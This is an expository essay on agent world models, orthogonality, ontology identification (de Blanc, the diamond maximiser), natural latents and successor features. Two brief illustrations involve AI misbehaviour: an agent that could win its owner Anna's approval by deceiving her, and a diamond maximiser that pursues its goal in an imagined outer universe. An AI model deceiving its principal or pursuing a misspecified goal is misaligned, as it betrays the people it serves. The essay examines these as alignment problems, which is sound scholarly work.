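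For example, suppose the heating agent has an option "make the sensor read warm", which it values at 0.6. It then notices that it could use either the boiler or the lamp. It thinks there is an even chance that both are worth 0.6 and an even chance that one is worth 0.9 and the other 0.3. If q is 1/2, the average is 0.6 in both cases, so the reflection principle holds. But after the split the agent can choose the better method, so it expects a value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

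This gain depends on the agent being able to choose between the parts. Splitting "make the sensor read warm" into using the boiler and using the lamp gives the agent a new choice, but splitting "the sensor reads warm" into cases where the room is warm or cold doesn't, because the agent can't choose which case it is in. Both kinds of split have the same form in Jeffrey's framework, which London and Mohseni use, because it treats options and states alike as propositions.

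The agent must also care about the difference. If it values only the reading, u₁ and u₂ must be equal (ignoring running costs), and it gains nothing from the split. The theorem measures the gain by the agent's new values, so it doesn't show that detail helps an agent achieve a goal we fixed in advance. London and Mohseni treat the new values as a more precise statement of commitments the agent already had. This naturally describes a person who has always cared about warm rooms but never thought about lamps, but it fits the coarse heating agent less well, because nothing in that agent's utility function favours warm rooms over cold ones.

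If each split has a cost, London and Mohseni's rule is to keep splitting as long as the next split's expected gain is at least its cost. With expected gains of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03 from successive splits and a cost of 0.05 for each, the agent should make the first two, for a net gain of 0.13. The rule assumes that every split gains less than the one before. Suppose a heating system has a valve and a pump with two settings each, all four combinations are equally likely, and the room warms only if the settings match. Distinguishing the valve's settings gives two options worth 0.5 each, the same as the original option, so this split gains nothing. Distinguishing the pump's settings as well gives four options, worth 1, 0, 0 and 1. At a cost of 0.1 per split, an agent following the rule would make no splits, although making both would give it a net gain of 0.3.

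London and Mohseni's main example is an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. They then notice that they can divide it in several ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. If each cares only about one part, and values it in proportion to their share of it, taking the part they want gives each a value of 1, compared with 0.5 from cutting the orange in half. If each gives the preferred part 80% of the weight, taking it is worth 0.8. If they have identical tastes, noticing the other ways to divide the orange doesn't help them.

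To generalise this, London and Mohseni use Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which selects the agreement with the highest product of the two players' gains over having no agreement. They argue that discovering separate parts raises both players' expected payoffs, and does so most when their tastes are opposed. But their proof assumes that extra possible agreements never lower a player's payoff under Nash's solution, which is false in general. Suppose the baker wants only rind, while the arborist cares equally about seeds and rind but finds half the seeds as good as all of them. If they can divide only the whole orange, Nash's solution is to cut it in half, which is worth 0.5 to the baker and 0.75 to the arborist. If they can divide the parts separately, the baker gets all the rind, worth 1, and the arborist gets the seeds, worth 0.5, so discovering the parts lowers the arborist's payoff.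 The theorem concerns averages over many possible tastes, so it may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

Another theorem concerns zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. As stated, it is that when a player splits an option, the total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero on average, as long as the players don't expect the resulting changes in their payoffs to be exactly opposed. This excludes chess and poker, where the rules keep the payoffs opposed. The proof in the appendix requires more, including that one player's gains don't tend to accompany the other's losses. Even when the total rises, the player who split the option may not benefit.

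### How choices reveal a model

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent has learned a predictive model if it is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. The theorem applies to such agents too.

Each goal is made up of one or more basic goals. A basic goal is to be in one of a set of situations, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n basic goals has depth n. Some goals allow several sequences, and completing any one of them is enough. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either fix a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action.

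The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, and each can be reached from any other. The transition probabilities never change. As before, the agent's failure rate δ limits how far its chance of success can fall below the best possible chance.

Suppose we want to find P, the probability that running the boiler in a cold room makes the room warm at the next step. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

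- Run the boiler now, and then, in the next ten attempts to warm a cold room with the boiler, succeed *at most* k times.
- Switch on the lamp now, and then, in the next ten such attempts, succeed *more than* k times.

The agent has unlimited time to return to a cold room between attempts. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its only real decision is which alternative to bet on, and its first action reveals that choice.

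If P is 0.7, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65 and "more than 7" a probability of 0.38. The best agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. We can offer the agent both bets at each k, see that it switches at 7, and estimate P as 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because the worse bet falls too far short of the better one. With δ = 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate is less certain.

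Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for running the boiler in a cold room and one for the result, and the opening action adds another. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. For goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| Depth n | Attempts | Maximum error, P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | Maximum error, P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 |
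|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.0105 | 0.032 |

Making the goals about 100 times as deep reduces the maximum error by a factor of ten. Even an agent that is only a tenth as likely as the best agent to achieve very deep goals must have learned accurate probabilities.

The bound is weak for rare events. If the boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down, the error at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 may be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without having learned that boilers can break down.

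The theorem takes the states as given, so the goals determine how much detail the agent needs. If every goal is about the sensor's reading, and the next reading depends only on the current one and the agent's action, the agent needs accurate probabilities only for readings to succeed. If some goals are about the room, it also needs accurate probabilities for the room. Requiring success at more finely described goals therefore raises the minimum detail the agent must learn. An agent with a single task may need only a very coarse model.

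Goal depth is essential too. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the next step, its choices put no limits on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. If it picks the boiler over a fan heater, the boiler must be at least as likely to warm the room, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01.

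They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. They estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simpler version of the procedure. With goals of depth up to 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. With goals of depth up to 600, the errors fell to 0.155 and 0.031. Deeper goals helped much less with the poorly trained agents, presumably because most of the error was in what those agents had learned. The method worked well on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

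These agents, however, were model-based. Each learned a table of transition probabilities and used it to plan. So the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would develop one, and the evidence for that claim is the theorem.

The theorem also leaves open what form the model takes. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but they don't claim that the agent consults a model or uses one to plan. An answer key to a physics exam likewise contains information about physics without reasoning about forces.

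Still, this result is stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby actually showed that the best regulator follows a deterministic policy. A policy that does the same thing in every state is deterministic, but it contains no information about the system.

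### Hidden states and random choices

The heating agent can't observe the room, so the original theorem doesn't cover it. Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents, and to agents that choose at random, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent's bets are less informative about P if it randomises. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best agent's chance of success, but its choices would not depend on P. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below 1/2, and its bound is looser. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.19 for 25 attempts and 0.013 for 2,500, compared with 0.105 and 0.0105 for an agent that never randomises.

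Surprisingly, the result extends to hidden states with no further loss of accuracy. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices still reveal the transition probabilities, because the goals are about the true states. An agent with no deadline can move at random and will eventually run the boiler in a cold room, whether or not it notices. It only has to get its opening bet right, which requires knowing how likely the boiler is to work.

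Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that the result does fail if the goals are about observations instead of states. The heating agent, for example, could want a warm reading or a warm room. It can succeed at goals about readings without knowing anything about the room, but it needs some knowledge of the room to succeed at a wide enough range of goals about it, even though it will never see the room.

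Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, one for every order in which the successes and failures could occur. In Cifuentes's version, the agent might have to choose between betting on three successes in a row and betting on a single failure. If P is 0.7, three successes have a probability of 0.343 and a single failure 0.3, so the best agent bets on the successes. If the choice is instead between four successes, with a probability of only 0.240, and a single failure, it bets on the failure. These two choices show that P lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

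### Agents that cope with changed environments

An agent may also have to keep succeeding when somebody changes its environment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat whose output has been connected to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room colder. An agent needs to know what causes what to cope with any such rewiring.

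Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem linking an agent's capability to the detail of its world model. As Levine describes it, the agent faces a family of *interventions*, each of which resets some variable in the environment or hides some of the agent's observations, and the agent knows which one is in force. If its expected utility stays within δ of the best possible under every intervention, then in almost all environments of the kind they consider, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does, and when δ = 0 the agent's choices determine the exact causal graph.

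The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients who have a certain gene and 20% of those who don't, while treatment B cures 60% of both. We vary the share α of patients who have the gene and tell the doctor its value. An optimal doctor switches from B to A when 0.9α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.6, which gives α ≈ 0.57. A doctor who thought A cured only 80% of patients with the gene would switch at α ≈ 0.67. Each switching point gives an equation, and with enough different interventions we can solve for all the probabilities.

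The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables its utility depends on, so it covers single decisions and not long plans. Richens and colleagues combine it with their own result and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A table of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal, but it may not show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. For example, a heating agent could have a perfect table in which the room temperature and the sensor reading always rise together. If somebody then holds a match to the sensor, the agent needs to know that the room temperature affects the reading and not the other way round.

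### Accurate models without competence

None of these theorems implies that an agent with a detailed and accurate model will be competent. Anyone can learn exactly what each turn of a Rubik's cube does to the coloured squares, which amounts to a perfect transition model with about 43 quintillion states, but most people who learn this still can't solve the cube. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. But an agent also needs the time and a method to do so, and they acknowledge that one with a good model could still fail because it plans badly. A finer model also takes more data to learn, so it may be less accurate than a coarse one after the same training.

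The theorems don't show that a detailed model gives an agent more goals of its own. In Richens and colleagues' setting, the goals are instructions, and an agent could carry out all of them well without pursuing anything between instructions. The theorem does imply that training an agent to succeed at many finely described goals will force it to learn about the distinctions in those goals. If it represents those distinctions as states in its model, the model can also express many preferences that nobody gave it as instructions, though the agent need not hold any of them.

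An observer also cannot use these methods to discover what an agent wants, because they work only if the observer already knows the goal. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone, since the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. For example, a heating agent that switches on the lamp may want a warm reading and know that the room will stay cold, or it may want a warm room and believe that the lamp will heat it.

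## Arguments about intelligence, concepts and goals

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. World models matter to this debate because a simple agent may lack the concepts a goal requires, and an agent that grows more intelligent may abandon the concepts its goals depend on.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom holds that, with some exceptions, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal (something it wants for its own sake), however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because it treats intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. For example, a brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

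Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for any goal. A chess program that searches for winning moves will search just as well for losing ones if a programmer reverses the sign of its scores. The definition doesn't require the goal to be reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning around it, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

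Bostrom allows an exception to his orthogonality thesis: a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. He adds that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He also gives a reason for an intelligent agent to drop some of its goals. Suppose the heating agent's utility function has a long section about floods. The agent loses 0.02 units a year by keeping this section, and each year there is a 1% chance that the section will improve its choices by 1 unit. The expected loss is twice the expected gain, so the agent should delete the section. Even an agent whose model can express complex goals may therefore have reason to keep its goals simple.

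In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally, because an agent could hardly function if it needed five planets' worth of material to describe its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was. He therefore defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

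Armstrong's main argument is that denying this has implausible consequences. If no efficient agent could have some goal G, then a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and huge resources. No course of training or evolution could produce such an agent either. He admits that the argument doesn't prove we could build an agent with any goal we liked.

He leaves out the low end of the scale because one can always make an agent stupider. But whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how we do this. The fine heating agent can still want a warm room if we slow down its planning, but not if we make it less capable by removing the room from its model.

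Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the thesis a weak and a strong form in his Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form is that if it is feasible to work out how to pursue a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be complicated or defective in any special way, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips needn't have any trouble either. But we couldn't make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero, however much the aliens paid us, so the thesis doesn't imply that a competent agent could have that goal.

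Both forms are about the whole range of possible designs, and the Arbital article accepts that a particular design may restrict an agent's goals. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent with vast but finite computing power, which can care only about functions of its sensory data. The coarse heating agent has the same limitation. The weak form still holds in this case because a designer who wants an agent to care about warm rooms can build a different one.

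### Does the exception damage the thesis?

Bostrom's exception rules out only the combination of low intelligence and complex goals. He uses the thesis to warn that a very intelligent machine needn't have human-like values, and the exception doesn't affect that warning. Such a machine could also keep any simple goal, since everything that can be expressed in a coarse model can still be expressed after the model is refined.

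Different goals require different concepts, though, so the boundary is not at a single level of intelligence. An agent needs only one extra yes-or-no feature in its model to want a room to be warm, but it needs a model of the tenant's mind to want the tenant to believe that the room is warm. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to want the spectators to enjoy the game, because its model contains only positions and moves. This is consistent with the thesis, because another program could combine the same chess skill with a model of the spectators.

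A simple agent doesn't escape the limit by pointing to a complex goal instead of representing it. For example, it could want whatever its owner, Anna, approves of. Its model then needs only two states, one in which Anna approves and one in which she doesn't. With such a model, the agent can't distinguish approval it earned by doing what Anna wanted from approval it got by deceiving her, which is the same problem the coarse heating agent has with the lamp.

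The exception is a bigger problem for a stronger claim sometimes made in the name of orthogonality, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes this from the weaker claim that any intelligence can be combined with any goal. Suppose half of all heating agents have the coarse model and half have the fine one, and each gets a random ranking of the states in its model. None of the coarse agents will have a goal that requires the fine model, but 96% of the fine agents will, so detail and goals are strongly related in that population. If every designer instead built agents that wanted warm readings, there would be no relationship at all. The weaker claim is true in both populations, so we can't use it to predict which one to expect.

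### What a thermostat wants

So far, we have supplied the labels for the states of the heating models. Nothing inside a two-state device makes one of its states mean "reads warm" rather than "tank full". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) uses a thermostat to examine where such meanings come from.

Dennett thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing them. He excludes a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, because attributing this desire to it lets us predict nothing we didn't already know. By this standard, we might credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires.

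A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Strictly, we can say only that it believes some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different inputs and outputs.

Dennett then imagines adding to the device. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition rules out some of the device's other possible uses. For example, a device that looks for shivering people is unsuited to controlling the temperature of a water tank. Eventually, keeping a room warm is practically the only job it could do, and Dennett is willing to say that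 it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

A more detailed world model can therefore express more goals, and richer links between the model and the world make it more definite what each of the agent's goals is about.

Internal detail without those links does not make a desire definite. The fine heating model contains a hidden condition and a reading that usually matches it, but a water tank with an unreliable gauge fits the same description. By Dennett's standard, the fine agent's desire for a warm room is therefore almost as indefinite as the coarse agent's desire for a warm reading. It would become more definite if the agent could also see people shivering. Dennett does give the existing wiring some weight, because he says the simple thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because somebody fastened it to that boiler. But this is a weak kind of meaning,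 since new wiring would change it completely.

Language makes desires more specific still. Dennett's example is a diner who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He doubts that a creature without language could want anything so exact. Language can also lead people to state a desire more precisely than they hold it. If you order baked beans and the waiter asks how many, you can distinguish 200 beans from 201, but you probably don't prefer one to the other.

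### Taylor's argument from changing ontology

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that intelligence and values are *oblique*, meaning that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. She rejects both the view that an agent can become more intelligent without any tendency for its values to change and the view that all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up with the same final goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that draws on her work, argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that change as they learn and values that learning doesn't affect.

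Her argument from ontology has four steps:

1. As agents become more intelligent, they tend to adopt more realistic accounts of what exists.
2. The most natural way to specify a utility function is to assign values to the things in such an account.
3. Intelligence and values are therefore correlated, because both are related to the agent's ontology.
4. Nobody has a satisfactory general method for carrying an old utility function over to a new ontology.

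Taylor suggests that a paperclip is a natural thing for an agent of roughly human intelligence to want. A much simpler agent would not have the concept, and a much more intelligent one might find the concept an odd way to divide up the world. She also points out that a goal has a shorter description if it reuses concepts the agent already needs for other purposes.

This argument works best against the claim that we should expect no relationship between intelligence and goals. It doesn't show that an intelligent agent can't want paperclips. If the new ontology refines the old one, the agent can keep its old utility function exactly, so the fourth step matters only when the new ontology replaces the old one.

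Taylor separately argues that an agent's choices don't reveal which parts of its reasoning are beliefs and which are values. Suppose we double the odds the heating agent gives to the pipes freezing tonight, and halve the utility of every outcome in which they freeze. The agent's choices stay the same, because the two changes cancel out. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. But we can halve those utilities only if the agent's outcomes include whether the pipes froze. The argument also concerns what an observer can infer, and an agent that stores its utilities separately from its probabilities could revise one without changing the other.

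One reply to Taylor was that the weak form of the orthogonality thesis survives her arguments. For any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality, some path of learning should still lead to a very intelligent agent with that utility function. Taylor's main target was the strong form, so she can accept much of this reply, although she thinks some values may be incompatible with any realistic ontology.

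Another reader asked why an agent's goals must be computationally tractable, since people often want things they can't bring about. Taylor answered that she meant something broader. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. The reader accepted this as a point about understanding a goal rather than working out how to achieve it.

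Being unable to represent a goal is different from being unable to achieve it. Anyone who knows what a prime factor is can want the factors of a 2,000-digit number, even if no computer could find them in a lifetime. A dog can't want them, even if someone gives it a machine that finds them instantly, because its model can't express the goal. Yudkowsky's payment test is about the ability to achieve a goal, and Bostrom's exception is partly about the ability to represent one.

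Another objection was that the failure to find a general method for translating goals is weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replied that a new ontology would ideally agree with the old one and only add detail, but changes in physics haven't been like that, so any translation has to distort something. Choosing the translation with the least distortion requires a way to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

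Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 0 would be complete convergence and 90 complete independence. One reader guessed 60. Taylor admits it is unclear what quantity she is estimating, so neither number is evidence of how strong the relationship is.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor by arguing that values change in a particular direction. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but claims that competition would favour agents that value intelligence itself, partly because a paperclip maximiser has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new ontology. One reader objected that ants do very well with little intelligence, and that large numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might beat a few clever ones. The essay has no data on either side, but it lists findings that would count against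 its claim, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training targets through large changes of ontology.

### When the new model doesn't contain the old one

The proof that a finer model can express every old goal applies only to refinements. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, points out that some changes in a model's level of detail are much harder than others. Sometimes the new theory explains each old category in its own terms. Sometimes many arrangements in the new theory correspond to one old category, and sometimes the two theories have no common measure. Pärnpuu also considers goals whose object turns out not to exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister.

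An agent's goal can depend on a category that has no exact counterpart in a better model of the world. Suppose an agent believes in Newton's physics and wants two lamps, on planets far apart, to light up at the same moment. It then learns special relativity, in which observers who move relative to each other can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous. The old state "both lamps light at the same moment" has no exact counterpart in the new model. The agent could choose one planet's frame of reference, or its own spacecraft's, but its old goal doesn't determine which.

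De Blanc tries to make such choices systematically, using a map φ from new states to old ones. His models have hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. Each action leads to another state with certain probabilities, and each state produces a sensor reading.

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from these names, φ should match them up perfectly. If they are nearly identical, φ should be nearly perfect. To measure how close it comes, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, it needn't be an exact inverse.)

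The two maps should let either model simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings.

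De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the correct distribution is P and the translated prediction is Q, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) ln(P(s)/Q(s)).

When the correct model is certain of the result, the divergence is −ln Q, where Q is the probability that the translation gives to that result. A perfect translation scores 0, and worse ones score higher. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all states and actions and for the sensor readings, then looks for the maps with the lowest total.

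In de Blanc's example of the corridor with an unexpected fifth cell, the agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. Different starting points led to different answers, so he kept only the best of his ten runs.

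| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model, according to φ | Chance of returning to the same cell after φ and then φ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1.000 |

The right end of the old corridor, where the agent wanted to stand, maps to the right end of the new one, so the agent should still go there. De Blanc thinks this is the most intuitive answer, but he mentions another. In the old corridor, the goal was both the right end and three steps from the left end. In the new one, these are different cells, and an agent that cared about the distance should stop one cell before the right end. The old utility function is consistent with both readings. The criterion favours the first because the sensor can detect the ends.

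De Blanc says that the round trip through both maps nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell has only a 28% chance of returning to itself and is more likely to become either one of its neighbours.

Predictions about the middle cell are also poor. If the agent steps right from there, it will certainly arrive in cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. The divergence for this prediction is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

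Yet assigning the middle cell entirely to the old second cell would be worse. A step left would then take the agent to the left end of the old corridor, which φ⁻¹ maps to the left end of the new one. The true result, cell 2, would have a probability of practically zero, making the divergence very large. Assigning the middle cell to the old third cell causes the same problem for a step right. The even split avoids ruling out the true result in either direction. It is the best compromise for prediction, and it doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

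### Criticisms of de Blanc's method

Taylor's objection about measuring distortion applies to this method. De Blanc's total weights mistakes equally, whether or not the agent cares about the cells involved. One could instead count mistakes about sensor readings twice, or weight each cell by how often the agent visits it. These choices could produce different maps and so different goals, and neither model determines which choice is right.

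Another criticism is that a new theory often comes with a way to translate from the old one. The experiments that support relativity also show how to convert old measurements of speed into new ones, and why the old theory works well at low speeds. An agent that ignores this information and searches for φ using only the structure of the models makes its task harder than necessary. But the agent with the two lamps could not use the conversion rules to choose a frame of reference.

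A different problem arises even when the new model is a refinement. Suppose a heating agent at first distinguishes temperatures only in bands of ten degrees, and prefers each band to the one below. A better thermometer then lets it distinguish single degrees. If each degree inherits the value of its band, the agent will be indifferent between 10 and 19 degrees, but will value going from 19 to 20 as much as it used to value moving up a whole band. This preserves the old preference exactly, although the designer probably wanted comfort to increase gradually.

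De Blanc's φ can blend old values, as it does for the middle cell, but here each degree lies wholly inside one band, so no blending is needed. The value could instead vary within each band, as long as it averaged out to the old value. This would leave nine of the ten values in each band undetermined, so the agent would need some further principle, such as a preference for smooth utility functions. Smoothness suits comfort, but it would be a mistake if the designer cared about whether the pipes froze, because utility should then change sharply at the temperature where they freeze.

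De Blanc lists several cases that his method doesn't cover, including models with time steps of different lengths and agents that get new sensors. The method requires both models to have the same actions and possible readings. An agent that becomes more capable by building new instruments would violate this condition.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal looks easier to define than a warm room, but we may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how to find them in the agent's model.

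Suppose an agent's designers know about atoms but not nuclei. They build the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms, each with a number for its element and a list of its bonds. The agent can easily count the diamonds in any such universe. It then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics.

This agent can't conclude that atoms have parts, because its model doesn't include that possibility. Its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms, where an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its camera. It will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. Nobody knows what it would do in practice, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe.

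If the designers allow the agent to replace its model, it still has to decide what counts as carbon. The natural definition, an atom with six protons in its nucleus, includes carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and is radioactive. Half of any sample of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. In the old model, carbon atoms never turned into other elements, so an agent that wants lasting diamonds and an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible today could have had the same utility function. They have reason to disagree once their model includes radioactive decay.

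The Arbital article compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. Somebody who learns exactly which mental abilities chimpanzees have, and which parts of the brain produce them, still has to decide how much those abilities matter. More facts about the parts don't determine how much to value an unfamiliar combination of them.

A commenter on the article argues that the problem comes from the choice of example, because no sensible designer would write out a complete model of the world by hand and define diamonds within it. An agent that learned what diamonds are from its observations could use the same process to find them again in a new theory. This seems right for ordinary diamonds. People recognised and wanted diamonds long before anyone knew that they were carbon, and the discovery of nuclei didn't change which stones they counted as diamonds. But this approach doesn't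 help with carbon-14, because the observations the agent learned from probably never depended on the difference between carbon-14 and other carbon.

### Concepts that survive a change of model

In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but use different hidden variables to explain it. A hidden variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

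- *Mediation.* Once we know the variable, the separate parts of the observations tell us nothing further about each other.
- *Redundancy.* We can work out the variable from any one of the parts alone.

Suppose a hall has 25 thermometers at its north end and 25 at its south end. Each shows only "warm" or "cold", and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If we know whether the hall is warm, we can learn nothing more about the southern readings from the northern ones. We can also work out whether the hall is warm from either group alone, because a majority of its 25 thermometers will be wrong only about one time in six million. The warmth of the hall is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

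The proof is short if we ignore these rare errors. Let N and S be the northern and southern readings, and let Λ be the old concept, the warmth of the hall. By redundancy, Λ = f(N) = g(S) for some functions f and g. Take any new model with a hidden variable M that meets the mediation condition, so that N and S are independent given M.

For a fixed value of M, f(N) and g(S) are also independent, but they are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. (If each were warm half the time, for example, they would disagree half the time.) So each value of M fixes the value of Λ, and there is a function φ with

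Λ = φ(M).

This is the kind of map that de Blanc was looking for, except that it never has to split a new state between two old ones. If the agent's old utility function was U(Λ), its new one can be U(φ(M)), and the agent ranks warm and cold halls exactly as before, whatever else the new model changes. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the two conditions do.

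The original heating agent, by contrast, has only one sensor, so another model could predict the same readings without representing the room at all. If the agent switched to that model, it would lose the goal of a warm room, but its predictions would be no worse.

The theorem also doesn't cover the most troublesome changes of ontology, because it assumes that both models make the same predictions. Agents usually replace a model because it made a wrong prediction. In de Blanc's example, three steps from the left end of the corridor reach the right end in the old model but not in the new one. A version of the theorem may still apply to the observations on which an old and a new theory agree, which would explain why goals about rooms and tables survive changes in fundamental physics. But it wouldn't apply to the goal about simultaneous lamps if that goal depends on differences in time that only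 the new theory describes correctly.

Even when φ exists, the agent may not be able to find it or compute it. A complete quantum description of the hall fixes whether the hall is warm, but the agent can know this without knowing how to work out the answer from the description. An agent could therefore have an accurate new model and a goal that can be expressed in it, and still be unable to tell which states satisfy the goal.

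Natural latents best protect goals about large, stable things that leave many traces. Every part of a large diamond is evidence that the stone is a diamond, so that concept is likely to survive a change of model. But if one atom in the stone is carbon-14, that fact leaves almost no trace elsewhere until the atom decays. Many of the preferences that only a detailed model makes possible are about details like this, and they are the ones an agent is most likely to lose when it replaces its model.

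## Experiments on trained networks

If an agent has learned from only one reward, it is hard to tell which other goals its model could support. Some researchers therefore build agents that learn about an environment before they have a goal. The researchers can then give the same trained network many goals and see which ones it can represent and which it can pursue.

### Goals as weighted sums of features

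Many of these agents build on a method called *successor features*. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step in an environment by d numbers, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

The features φ are part of the agent's description of the world, and the weights w are its goal. An animal might have one feature for food and one for water, with weights that depend on whether it is hungry or thirsty.

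A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows the policy. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of these totals.

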